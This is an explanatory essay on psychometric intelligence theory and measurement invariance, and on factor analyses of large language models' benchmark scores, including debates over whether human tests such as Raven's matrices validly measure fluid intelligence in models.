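Even where Gf and g coincide as factors, a single test measures either one only roughly. Gignac argued in 2015 that Raven's test is not a pure measure of g, although many psychologists had used it as one. Scores on a pure measure would depend only on g and chance.

Kvist and Gustafsson's figures support him. Across all applicants, two number-series tests loaded 0.81 and 0.87 on Gf, while Raven's test loaded only 0.59 on Gf and 0.24 on visual processing. Those two factors together account for about 54 per cent of the variation in Raven scores, whereas Gf alone accounts for 66 and 76 per cent of the variation in the number-series scores. The rest of the variation in Raven scores comes from chance and from features specific to the test.

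To find how closely a test is related to g, one multiplies the loadings along each path from the test to g and adds the results. In the Swedish-schooled group, Raven's test is connected to g through Gf (0.54 × 0.98) and visual processing (0.25 × 0.37), which gives 0.62. A test in which people pick out antonyms is connected through Gc (0.79 × 0.80), which gives 0.63. The antonym test therefore measures g about as well as Raven's test does, although Gf itself is nearly identical to g. Kvist and Gustafsson suggest that this is why knowledge tests can have the highest g loadings in some studies even though the Gf factor coincides with g. They cite work by Mårdberg and Carlstedt, who split each test into halves to separate chance variation from variation specific to the test, and found that the specific variation was larger in reasoning and spatial tests than in verbal ones.

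One remedy is to combine tests with different content. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that tests of deductive reasoning are mostly verbal, while tests of inductive reasoning often use figures. A good test should probably cover both kinds of reasoning, as well as quantitative reasoning, or at least not rely heavily on one kind. Suppose a verbal, a numerical and a figural test each load 0.7 on Gf and otherwise share nothing. Their average correlates with Gf at 0.86, because the influences specific to each test partly cancel out. The average of three matrix tests would have a lower correlation with Gf, because the influences specific to matrices would affect all three.

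### General factors without a general ability

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes two meanings of g. Psychometric g is a well-established pattern in the correlations between test scores. Psychological g is a single capacity proposed to produce that pattern, though several theories explain it without assuming such a capacity.

The oldest explanation of why test scores correlate that doesn't assume a general ability comes from Godfrey Thomson. He suggested in 1916 that every test draws on many small processes and that any two tests share some of them. If two tests each depend equally on ten independent processes and share six, their scores correlate at 0.6, even though none of the processes is a general ability.

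Kovacs and Conway published a later version, process overlap theory, in 2016. They propose that almost all kinds of tests require certain executive processes, such as controlling attention and keeping track of goals, while other processes, such as picturing an object from a different angle, matter only for some tests. Solving an item requires every process it draws on, so someone who loses track of goals will fail items of many kinds, even with a good vocabulary or strong spatial skills. Tests of fluid reasoning depend most heavily on the executive processes. The theory therefore predicts that Gf will be very close to g, as Gustafsson found, and this prediction does not require a general ability that causes either.

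Mutualism, which van der Maas and colleagues proposed in the same context in 2006, starts with abilities that have nothing in common and assumes that they help one another to grow. A larger vocabulary, for instance, makes an arithmetic lesson easier to follow. In a simplified version with two abilities, a person ends up with

ability 1 = limit 1 + m × ability 2

ability 2 = limit 2 + m × ability 1

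Each limit is the level the person would reach in that ability without any help from the other, and m is the strength of the help. Substituting the second line into the first gives

ability 1 = (limit 1 + m × limit 2) / (1 − m²)

and the same holds for ability 2 with the limits exchanged. Both abilities now depend on both limits, so they correlate even if the limits do not. If the limits are uncorrelated and vary equally between people, the correlation is 2m / (1 + m²), or 0.55 when m is 0.3. With many abilities of this kind, a factor analysis finds a general factor, although the model contains no general ability.

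Correlations from a single testing session cannot distinguish these theories from Spearman's, because all of them predict a positive manifold. Studies that follow people over time can help distinguish them. Kievit and colleagues found that vocabulary and matrix reasoning each predicted growth in the other, which favours mutualism, at least in adolescents and young adults.

In 2003 Borsboom and colleagues raised a more basic problem. Even if a one-factor model fits perfectly, the factor describes how people differ from one another. If everyone in a group had the same ability, their scores would differ only by chance, and the correlations and the general factor would disappear, even though each person would reason just as before. Relations between people can even run in the opposite direction from relations within one person. For example, people who exercise a lot tend to have slower resting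 heartbeats, but anyone's heart beats faster during exercise.

A loading of 0.8 on g means that g accounts for 64 per cent of the variance in test-takers' scores, not that a process called g makes up 64 per cent of what someone does to solve a matrix problem. To learn how a person or model solves a problem, researchers need other evidence, such as errors, the effects of changing the task and, in people, eye movements.

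### Twelve tests and 591 language models

In 2023, Burnell and colleagues carried out the first factor analysis of language models, using scores from 29 models instead of people. Scores on different tasks correlated at 0.56 on average, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026). The researchers extracted three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Their statistical model fitted the data poorly, as they had expected with so few language models.

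Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024). In March 2024 they downloaded scores from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and kept 591 models for their main analysis. They chose 12 tests and assigned them in advance to four broad abilities from the CHC model. Nine of the 12 use questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions.

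| Intended ability | Tests |
|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning (Gf) | HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a scene); GSM8K (arithmetic word problems); elementary mathematics |
| Quantitative knowledge | Three sets of mathematics questions, one of them covering statistics, algebra and econometrics |
| Reading and writing | Questions on passages about European history; the same for US history; WinoGrande (completing an ambiguous sentence) |
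| Domain-specific knowledge | Law and ethics; health; miscellaneous facts |

In the language models, all 66 correlations between pairs of tests were positive, and they averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. Ilić and Gignac had predicted four broad abilities under a general factor, but that structure could reproduce the correlations only if two of the abilities had a negative amount of variation independent of the general factor, which is impossible.

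Ilić and Gignac then searched for a structure that did fit, and settled on a general factor for all 12 tests, a weaker factor for the tests of reading and knowledge, and three extra links between pairs of similar tests. The general factor accounts for 65.6 per cent of the variation in the models' scores, compared with 40 to 50 per cent in people. This structure fits well, but they chose it after seeing the data, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

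Ilić and Gignac found no separate Gf factor. In people, that can mean that Gf and g coincide. When Kvist and Gustafsson modeled a general factor together with the broad factors, g accounted for what the Gf tests had in common, leaving no separate Gf factor. But their Gf tests clearly belonged together as measures of Gf, and Ilić and Gignac's did not. In Ilić and Gignac's published correlations, the three Gf tests correlate at an average of 0.55 with one another and 0.68 with the other nine tests. HellaSwag correlates at 0.95 with WinoGrande, a reading test, and at only 0.45 with elementary mathematics.

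The likely explanation is that these are poor tests of Gf. One HellaSwag item describes a woman with a bucket and a dog running around to avoid a bath, and the model can choose what happens next using ordinary knowledge of dogs and baths. The other two tests depend on school arithmetic. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that their Gf tests were at best acceptable and that none used matrices. Their results therefore don't settle whether models have a separate fluid ability, and the strong general factor comes from a battery with very little fluid reasoning.

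The set of questions on statistics, algebra and econometrics had the highest loading on the general factor, 0.96. Ilić and Gignac compare this with Gignac's 2015 finding that arithmetic tests were the strongest indicators of g in three large test batteries for people. The resemblance is suggestive, but a model could do well on such questions either because it has learned more mathematics or because it reasons better.

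The correlations are high partly because many of the tests were long, so chance had little effect on the scores. But the average correlation was still 0.63 for the six shortest tests. The battery was also narrow, since every test was in text. Verbal tests given to people correlate at 0.55 to 0.60, so narrowness explains some of the gap too, though probably not all of it.

A model's scores can vary widely when it repeats the same test. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the same visual memory game three times. Its scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.41 with a standard deviation of 0.38. This is an exception to Ilić and Gignac's further suggestion that models give steadier results than people because they have no moods or physical states.

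### Copies, size and release dates

Studies of people count each person once, but many entries on public leaderboards of language models are versions of the same few originals. Developers can make these versions by training an existing model further (fine-tuning), combining the weights of several models (merging), or storing the weights less precisely to save memory (quantization). In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) use the term pseudo-replication for counting such versions as independent cases. This makes results look more precise than they are and biases them towards the model families with the most entries. If 600 entries came from 20 originals, the sample would in some respects be closer to 20 independent cases than to 600.

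To address this, Ilić and Gignac removed near-duplicates from their initial 3,862 entries, then removed models that had similar names and the same size. Their larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models gave much the same results as the sample of 591. But models with different names can be derived from the same original model, so many related models probably remained.

Model size, measured by the number of parameters, is another possible source of the general factor. In Ilić and Gignac's data, size correlated at 0.54 with the general factor, and the steepest gains came below 10 billion parameters. Kearns argues that the dominant factor in studies like theirs is largely a stand-in for size.

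Kearns used a later version of the same leaderboard, which included 4,576 models by the time it closed. Scores on 19 tasks correlated at 0.64 on average. After Kearns subtracted the part of each score that model size predicted, the average fell to 0.48, so size explains some of the positive manifold but leaves much of it unexplained.

Kearns also reports that the dominant factor disappears once the statistical model treats size as a cause of ability, but the published figures suggest that it disappears because of a separate correction for the way percentage scores flatten out near the top and bottom of the scale. An ordinary factor analysis gave one factor with 72 per cent of the shared variation. With the correction alone, the three largest factors had 41, 37 and 14 per cent. Adding size as well barely changed the split, to 41, 36 and 14 per cent.

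A smaller factor appeared in all these versions, with its highest loadings on a few difficult tasks such as tracking shuffled objects, in which a model must work out who holds what after a series of swaps. This resembles the binding of things to roles that Chuderski considers central to fluid intelligence. Four tasks from one benchmark are weak evidence for a fluid factor in models, but they are closer to the definition of Gf than HellaSwag is.

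Release dates raise correlations in the same way as model size. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task. In Krakauer's data, release date accounts for 47 per cent of the variation in scores on GSM8K and 72 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, so the correlations with date are about 0.69 and 0.85. Even if nothing else connected the two tests, their scores would have a correlation of about 0.58, the product of those two correlations.

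A factor that rises with size or date may still reflect an ability. Schooling also raises people's scores on many tests at once, and psychologists do not conclude from this that educated people lack general ability. Extra parameters and training data might improve one process that a model uses in every test, or they might add thousands of separate facts and skills that increase together. Both would produce a positive manifold, and a factor analysis of the scores could not distinguish between them.

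### Newer models and newer analyses

Hardy and colleagues analysed the answers of more than 4,000 models to individual questions from six benchmarks. They compared six possible structures and preferred one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. The general factor rose steeply with model size, while most of the separate factors hardly changed. The factor for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, was one exception and continued to rise.

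Some of Hardy and colleagues' checks weaken the case for treating each benchmark as a test of a distinct ability. When they assigned questions to benchmarks at random, the more flexible structures still fitted well. Even the best structures underestimated how closely questions from different benchmarks were related. Only one of the models in the leaderboard's top 1 per cent remained there when they ranked the models by the general factor.

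They also suggest that larger models gain little in complex reasoning, because the separate factors for two reasoning benchmarks stayed flat as model size increased. But those factors contain only what is left of the scores after the analysis removes the general factor. If the general factor already includes most of what reasoning contributes, as it seems to in people, the separate factors could stay flat while reasoning improved a great deal.

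Other researchers have found different numbers of factors. Haznitrama and colleagues found a single general factor in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) reports eight factors, including general language understanding and graduate-level scientific and legal reasoning, and concludes that model size matters little for seven of them. The choice of method explains much of the difference. The eight-factor analysis used varimax, which keeps the factors uncorrelated and spreads the shared variation among them, so a dominant general factor was unlikely to emerge. Spearman and Thurstone disagreed about human abilities for similar reasons.

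Most of these analyses provide little evidence about reasoning models. Hardy et al. and Kearns used the same leaderboard, which stopped accepting models in March 2025 because its benchmarks no longer covered what newer models could do. Krakauer included models released up to December 2025, but only 19 had scores on all five main tests.

Krakauer used principal component analysis, which first finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation. This first component captured 90 per cent of the variation, and 77 per cent after Krakauer removed the trend over time. Principal component analysis tends to give higher percentages than factor analysis because it does not separate out the variation specific to each test.

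Krakauer then compared three periods, using four tests. The first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80 per cent among seven models from the following six months, and 64 per cent among four models released after reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Krakauer interprets the decline as a sign that models are becoming more specialised.

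Four models are too few to support this, as Krakauer acknowledges. With four models, three components always capture all the variation, so even unrelated scores would give a sizeable first component. Ceiling effects could also explain the decline. When every new model gets nearly full marks on a test, the small differences that remain are mostly chance, and correlations with other tests fall. When Krakauer added the models one at a time to a single sample, the first component still captured more than 90 per cent of the variation at every step.

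Krakauer's other evidence for specialisation comes from the correlations that remain after subtracting the first component. Seven of the ten were negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24. The subtraction alone would produce nearly the same average. The five tests had almost equal weight in the first component, so each model's five remaining scores must add up to about zero. If some of those scores are above average, others have to be below it, which forces the average correlation to about −1/4. The pattern within the ten is more informative. Competition mathematics and GPQA Diamond remained positively correlated (0.59), and so did arithmetic word problems and programming (0.53). This might reflect a difference between hard reasoning and routine procedures, but the evidence comes from only 19 models.

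Epoch AI's larger database also shows one strong dimension and some weaker structure. The median correlation is 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a borderline second component that separates models that are good at agentic tasks, in which they act over many steps, from models that are good at vision and mathematics. "Claudiness" refers to Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Neither set of skills looks much like fluid reasoning as psychologists define it.

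A more direct approach is to add proper Gf tests to the battery. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten recent models, most of them reasoning models, a set of tests that included matrix problems in text and in pictures. Scores on the whole set correlated positively with scores on standard benchmarks. But with only ten models, an observed correlation of 0.6 is compatible with a true value from about zero to 0.9. This sample is too small to show whether the matrix problems measure something separate.

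### Achievement or intelligence

In *Defining intelligence*, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) propose using "artificial general intelligence" to mean the variation that AI systems' scores on different tasks have in common, whereas most people use it to mean a level of ability, usually a human one. Under the proposed definition, even a group of weak models could show general intelligence if the models that did better on one task also did better on others.

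But they define intelligence itself as the capacity to achieve new goals, and require any test of it to be new to the test-taker. They count success after training on similar tasks as achievement or expertise instead. They conclude that current evidence supports artificial achievement more than artificial intelligence. Ilić and Gignac leave the same question open for their general factor, which they call artificial general ability.

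A model's test score does not show whether the questions were new to it, so correlations between scores cannot show this either. Kvist and Gustafsson knew where the people in their study had gone to school, so they could compare applicants with similar opportunities to learn. A comparable study of models would need several groups of models, each trained on similar data, and a battery with good verbal, numerical and figural tests of Gf. The leaderboard studies had neither, and their models differed in training data, size and design. Developers often do not publish what the training data contained.

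## When equal scores mean equal ability

Two test-takers can have the same score without having the same ability. If one of them has practised similar problems for weeks, or knows the alphabet better in a test made of letters, their scores mean different things. Psychologists faced this difficulty long before language models existed, because they compare people who differ in language, schooling and generation. Their condition for such comparisons is measurement invariance, which the psychometrician William Meredith defined in 1993:

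P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability)

The left side is the probability that a person of a given ability in a given group gets a given score. The right side leaves out the group. The two are equal if people of the same ability have the same chance of each score regardless of group. The groups can still have different average scores, as long as the difference comes from ability.

Suppose groups A and B take a letter-series item. Each group has 50 people of low ability and 50 of high, but group B grew up with a different alphabet. Groups C and D take an item made of figures. They are equally familiar with the figures, but group C has 75 people of high ability and group D has only 25.

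| | Low-ability people who pass | High-ability people who pass | Everyone who passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter item, group A | 20 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 60 of 100 |
| Letter item, group B | 10 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 40 of 100 |
| Figure item, group C | 10 of 25 | 60 of 75 | 70 of 100 |
| Figure item, group D | 30 of 75 | 20 of 25 | 50 of 100 |

Both items produce a gap of 20 percentage points, so the last column alone doesn't show whether invariance holds. On the letter item, a high-ability person has an 80 per cent chance of passing in group A and a 60 per cent chance in group B, so invariance fails. On the figure item, the chance is 80 per cent in both groups, and group C does better only because it has more high-ability people.

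Nobody can observe ability directly, so researchers check invariance by giving both groups several tests and fitting the factor model to each group. The model needs one more term for this:

score = baseline + loading × factor + remainder

The baseline is the expected score of someone whose factor value is zero. If a test has different loadings in the two groups, its scores depend more on the factor in one group than in the other. If only the baseline differs, one group scores higher by a fixed amount at every level of ability. The loadings and baselines must both match before a difference in average scores can count as a difference in the factor.

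This check can miss a disadvantage that affects every test. Suppose unfamiliarity with testing lowers group B's scores on all the tests, in proportion to each test's loading on the factor. The scores would then be the same as if group B had less of the factor, and no analysis of the scores alone could distinguish the two explanations.

### Rising scores across generations

During the twentieth century, average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three IQ points per decade in many countries. At that rate, someone with an average score fifty years ago would have an IQ of 85 by today's standards. The rise was largest on tests of abstract reasoning such as Raven's, which psychologists had thought were relatively insensitive to culture. Psychologists call this rise the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. They have argued ever since about whether people really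 became so much more able.

If generations differed only in the abilities behind the scores, measurement invariance would hold between them. Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004) tested this in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* with five sets of data, including Dutch results on the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale from 1967 to 1999. Invariance failed because on some subtests, though not all, people from different generations with the same ability had different expected scores. This could happen on a vocabulary test if a rare word became common.

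Such changes can reverse a result. Fuchs (2025), in *Measurement-invariant IQ trajectories*, recounts that in 2015 researchers reported a fall in French IQ scores. Gonthier and colleagues later traced the fall to a failure of invariance and found that the real change was a rise.

In 2013 Fox and Mitchum suggested that people's answers had changed because later generations are better at matching things that are alike only in an abstract way. Their first test of the idea used Raven's matrices, but it compared younger adults with older ones, so age might have explained the result. Their 2014 paper, *Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores*, removed this problem by comparing two generations at the same age. It used 60 series items, 30 made of letters and 30 made of months and days.

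The items differ in how abstract a match they require. In the series *a y b y c y d y*, the repeated *y* shows where each step ends, so the solver needs only the alphabet to see that *e* comes next. In *a b b c d d e f f*, no letter stays the same from one step to the next. The solver has to see that *b*, *d* and *f* each fill the last two places in a group of three, and that *g* starts the next group.

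Fox and Mitchum analysed the answers of 511 people born between 1899 and 1920 and 723 born between 1921 and 1940, all aged 58 to 79 when tested. The later generation scored 0.38 standard deviations higher, or about 6 IQ points. Fox and Mitchum used a statistical model to estimate each person's overall ability and, separately, their abstraction, which reflected how well they did on the more abstract items. As predicted, people from the later generation had higher abstraction estimates than people from the earlier generation with the same overall ability.

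The more abstract items may also require people to hold more in mind, so the difference might partly reflect working memory. Fox and Mitchum reject this explanation because it assumes that anyone with enough memory can recognise an abstract pattern. That may be true of the students in most laboratory studies but not of people born in 1900. A skill that hardly varies within one generation can vary a lot between generations, and studies of a single generation would miss that variation.

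Whether this counts as a rise in fluid intelligence (Gf) depends on how Gf is defined. Recognising abstract similarities is a large part of solving a matrix problem. Flynn argued in 1987 that the gains were not in real intelligence, but by 1999 he regarded them as genuine improvements in skills that modern societies value. He later wrote that schooling had taught people to see the world through "scientific spectacles", meaning that they had learned to classify things abstractly and reason about hypothetical cases.

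Some recent gains also pass the test of invariance. Fuchs compared four representative samples from German-speaking countries, 1,223 people in all, who took Raven's standard test between 2001 and 2024. Scores did not change in the first decade but then rose, for a total gain of 0.61 standard deviations, or about 4 IQ points per decade on average. Because this gain passed the test of invariance, it is better evidence of a real gain than a rise in raw scores alone would be. However, the analysis could not distinguish a real gain from greater familiarity with matrix puzzles, if that familiarity helped people on all the items.

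*Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* reports a decline in figural reasoning among German 15-year-olds, after checks meant to separate changes in ability from changes in how the test items work. These checks mattered because the pupils took the test on paper in 2012 and on computers afterwards. In Austria, according to *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*, scores rose in almost every domain between 2005 and 2018 while the correlations between tests weakened. This suggests that the gains came more from specific skills than from a general ability.

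### Practice, coaching and memory training

Individuals can also raise their scores, and much faster than generations do. *Retesting in Selection* (Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues, 2007) pooled 50 studies of people who took ability tests more than once. The average gain was about a quarter of a standard deviation, or 4 IQ points, and was larger when people had coaching or took the identical test again. Taking a test is unlikely to change how well someone reasons, so most of the gain probably comes from knowing the format, remembering items and using the time better. In line with this, *Score Gains on g-Loaded Tests* (te Nijenhuis, van Vianen and van der Flier, 2007) found that retest gains were smallest on the tests that load most heavily on g.

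Practice can also make a score more informative. In two of the three experiments by Lösche and his colleagues, matrix scores correlated more strongly with working memory among pupils who had learned the rules beforehand. When people score low because they misunderstand a test, their scores are a poor measure of their reasoning, and an explanation can correct this. Comparing a coached person with an uncoached one is unfair, but giving everyone the same coaching may improve the comparison.

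Some researchers hoped to raise Gf itself by training working memory. In *Improving Fluid Intelligence with Training on Working Memory*, Jaeggi, Buschkuehl and colleagues (2008) used a task called dual n-back. People see a square in changing positions while they hear a series of letters, and respond when the position or the letter matches the one a set number of steps earlier. The number of steps goes up as they improve. After 8 to 19 days of training for about 25 minutes a day, participants' scores on matrix tests had risen more than a control group's, and the people who trained longest gained most.

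Weaknesses in the study allowed other explanations. The control group did no training, so the trained group might have improved more only because they expected to and tried harder. Each person took only one kind of reasoning test, and most had 10 minutes for a test that normally takes about 45, so they may have learned to work faster.

Redick, Shipstead and colleagues (2013) addressed these problems in *No Evidence of Intelligence Improvement After Working Memory Training*. One group did 20 sessions of dual n-back, another did 20 sessions of a visual search task, and a third did no training. Everyone took several tests of Gf, and tests of other abilities, before, during and after training. Both trained groups got better at the task they practised, but the n-back group did not gain more than the others on any of the ability tests.

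Au and colleagues pooled 20 studies of n-back training in 2015 and found a small benefit for Gf, equivalent to 3 or 4 IQ points. A year later, Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme reviewed a larger set of memory-training studies and found no reliable benefit for non-verbal reasoning when the control group had also trained on something. The second result is more convincing because comparing two groups that both trained removes the effect of expecting to improve.

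People with more working memory capacity tend to have higher Gf, but this failure shows that the correlation reveals little about the effects of training. The n-back group became very good at a task that is supposed to depend on working memory, but they mostly seem to have learned a skill for that task. A gain on one test is good evidence of a gain in ability only if people also improve on different tests they have not practised.

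### What a fair comparison with models requires

The idea of giving human intelligence tests to computers is older than language models. *AI Psychometrics* (2026) credits Allen Newell, a founder of AI research, with proposing that AI programs take the Wechsler scale or the Stanford-Binet. Invariance is much harder to establish between people and models than between two generations of people, and four conditions are especially important.

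The test should make the same demands on people and language models. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a test for people and machines should not depend on knowledge that only people acquire, or give machines an advantage unrelated to intelligence, such as fast reactions. The demands can also differ by accident. In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026), researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 each of 21 physics questions 30 times. On one question, 87 per cent of first-year physics students had answered correctly, but the model chose the wrong answer in 97 per cent of attempts. The researchers attributed this to a fault in the English translation. Someone who saw only the model's total score would take those wrong answers as a gap in its knowledge of physics.

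People and models may be doing different things even when a change in a task affects both in the same direction. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 54 language models with people on text versions of 13 psychological tasks. One was an n-back task with lures, which match a recent item but not the one n steps back. Both people and models responded wrongly to lures more often than to comparison items, but the models also responded wrongly to ordinary non-matching items far more often than people did. Looking only at the effect of lures would have made the models' memory errors seem similar to people's.

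People and models should also have had comparable exposure to the type of test. Researchers can't remove what a model has already learned, but they can give every model practice before the test. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) first trained each model on a single problem with a known answer. They then had it attempt the benchmark's questions repeatedly and rewarded whichever answer it gave most often, without using the correct answers.

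Wang and Heckel applied this to a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters and to several versions that other developers had trained further for reasoning. By the developers' own figures, those versions scored an average of 27 percentage points higher than the original. After all the models received the practice, the gap nearly disappeared. The original did about as well on held-back questions as on the practice questions, so it had not just adapted to those particular questions.

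Wang and Heckel conclude that much of the apparent improvement in reasoning came from familiarity with the task. But the practice rewarded each model's most frequent answer, which could have improved its reasoning as well as its grasp of the format. One version, which its developers had trained on a stronger model's output, kept an advantage. The experiment therefore shows that unequal exposure can account for most of a large gap, but not that it always does.

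If a matrix score means the same thing in people and in models, it should predict similar things in both, such as success on unfamiliar problems in other formats. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) found that models' scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality did not match their behaviour on related tasks. These attitude tests ask for opinions rather than correct answers, so ability tests might do better, but this would need to be tested.

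Finally, researchers have to define the test-taker, which is obvious for a person but less so for a model. A model's answers can change when a user rewords the prompt, changes a setting or runs the same question again, and the harness (the software around the model) may let it take notes or run code. A score could describe the weights alone or the weights with a certain prompt and harness. Reports of an IQ for "the model" usually don't specify which.

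### Training on similar items as coaching

Training a model on problems like those in a test is similar to coaching a person for it. Both can raise a score by making the format and the usual rules familiar. Gulliksen's criterion for coaching, whether the test-taker also improves at other things, works for models too.

The comparison with a coached person fails in other respects. The person could reason and could have taken the test before the coaching. A language model has no such starting point, because it cannot produce a sentence without training. Its original training text may include discussions of matrix problems and their solutions, so a researcher cannot assume that such problems are new to a model just because no one deliberately trained it on the test.

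A model can also train on far more matrix problems than the few hundred a person might work through, because a developer can write a program that generates as many as the training can use. These problems could cover nearly every combination of the five common types of rule in Raven's advanced test without including any of its items. A high score would then show skill with those rules, but it would be weak evidence that the model could find a new kind of rule.

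The failure of memory training in people does not show that training a model on one task cannot improve it on others. Training changes the weights a model uses for every answer, and a model rewarded for correct mathematics might learn to check its steps in other subjects. Researchers can test this more easily in models than in people, because they can keep a copy of the model from before the training and compare it with the trained copy on many tests. Taking one test does not affect how either copy performs on the next.

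### The case for AI-specific tests

In *Position* (2026, first released in 2025), Sühr, Dorner and colleagues call on researchers to stop using human tests on AI and to build tests specific to AI. They compare the current practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor might show a number, but the robot has no pulse, and a reading of zero would not mean it was dead.

Psychologists use the answers of a particular group, such as English-speaking adults, to choose a test's items and work out what the scores mean. Sühr and colleagues argue that a language model does not belong to that group, so its answers may relate differently to the trait. They add that the trait might not exist in models, or might take another form, because psychologists derived it from how people think, feel and behave.

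They also object that many studies were almost bound to find that models resemble people. Some researchers have concluded that a model's personality is human-like because its average scores are close to those of people. In one human sample, averages on a five-point scale ranged from 2.89 to 3.66. A model that chose the same option every time could also average about 3, because some statements on personality questionnaires are scored in reverse. The objection is weaker for matrix tests, where always choosing the same option would score only about as well as guessing.

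To show how invariance can fail, Sühr and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a 60-item personality questionnaire 100 times and treated the results as if they came from 100 people. In a human sample, a statement about being inventive had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the trait accounted for 36 per cent of the variation in answers to it. For GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so the trait accounted for about 6 per cent.

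Repeated runs of one model are weak evidence about how models differ from one another. Asking one model 100 times is more like testing one person 100 times than testing 100 people, and the variation between runs may be little more than chance. On 18 of the 60 items, GPT-4's answers did not vary. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable.

Other evidence also suggests that personality questionnaires work differently in models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites a study by Dorner and colleagues in which three models tended to agree both with statements and with their opposites. Their answers could look reliable by the usual measure even though the answers lacked the factor structure found in people. Neither finding comes from a reasoning test, so although they are a reason to check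 matrix tests in models, they do not show that such tests fail.

Invariance can also fail between models. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU's exam questions include 1,763 on law and only 303 on chemistry. Extra training on law would therefore raise a model's average score considerably, but few people would call that an increase in general intelligence.

### The case for revalidating human tests

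Psychologists adapt tests for new populations by collecting new data and checking the interpretation again, and they could do the same for language models. Sühr and colleagues allow for this, but they object to reading a score as a measure of a human trait unless someone has revalidated both the trait and the statistical model for language models. So they disagree with people who use human tests partly about who has to provide the evidence, and when.

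*MindShift* (2025) argues that validity depends on the particular test, so researchers have to judge each case separately. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) argues that researchers should check the assumptions behind each human test, adapt some tests, and develop new ones where the human trait does not fit AI systems.

A test designed only for AI would not settle whether models have fluid intelligence in the sense that people do. People would have to take the test too, and researchers would again have to establish invariance, meaning that the test measures the same ability in both groups. New tests also need to be validated. In the study of 25 models, for example, the models' descriptions of themselves on an AI-specific personality questionnaire differed from how they behaved.

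The evidence needed depends on the claim. Someone who uses "fluid intelligence" for any capacity to solve unfamiliar problems has to show that the problems were unfamiliar and that success extends to other kinds of problem, but not that models make the same errors as people. Someone who means the human process has to show much more. A developer who only wants to know which of two models does better on a set of tasks needs neither kind of evidence, and Sühr and colleagues accept benchmarks for that purpose.

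Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in another paper titled *Position*, make a case for applying psychometric methods to AI. Kyllonen is one of the authors. They recommend item response theory, which estimates the chance that a test-taker with a given ability will answer a particular item correctly:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − b)))

Here *b* is the item's difficulty, *a* is how sharply it separates people of higher and lower ability, and *c* is the chance of guessing correctly. A matrix item with eight options has a *c* of about 1/8. If *a* is 1 and a person's ability equals the item's difficulty, the chance of success is 0.125 + 0.875 × 0.5, or 56 per cent. If the same item were one unit harder for models, a model with the same ability as that person would have a 36 per cent chance. Invariance requires *a*, *b* and *c* to be the same for people and models.

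Zhuang and colleagues estimate these values from models' answers. The method can reveal faulty items, because better models may do worse on them than weaker ones. An ability of 1.6 on this scale means 1.6 standard deviations above the average model in the sample. It can be compared with human ability only if people have answered some of the same items and those items work the same way for people and models.

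### What data revalidation would need

To revalidate a matrix test, researchers would need answers to individual items from both people and models, collected under conditions as similar as possible. Total scores would not be enough, since two test-takers can get the same total by solving different items. Each model would have to attempt each item several times, so that researchers could separate chance from stable differences. The items would also have to vary widely in difficulty, because researchers can't use items that every model solves to tell the models apart.

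Related research gives reason to expect that the same items differ in difficulty for people and language models. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews attempts to estimate item difficulty from models' responses instead of testing people. The estimates partly preserve the order from easy to hard, but the values can be far off. In one case, human difficulties were between −2 and 2, and the typical error was 1.90. If the difficulties were spread evenly over that range, giving every item a difficulty of 0 would produce a typical error of about 1.15.

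Sampling models is another obstacle, because many available models derive from a few originals. Researchers would need many separately trained models and would have to say which larger population those models represent. They would also need to know what each model was trained on, or else give every model the same practice beforehand, as Wang and Heckel did. New models appear so quickly that a sample could be out of date before researchers finished the analysis.

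The battery would need several kinds of reasoning test, tests of knowledge, and some unfamiliar tasks to serve as outside criteria. *CogBattery* provides part of what is needed, because it compares models with people under separate conditions within each task. Hou and colleagues also found that grouping tasks by the human ability they are supposed to measure had no reliable advantage over random groupings of the same size in predicting models' results. With 54 models and 13 tasks, this finding does not rule out a human-like structure, but it does not support assuming one.

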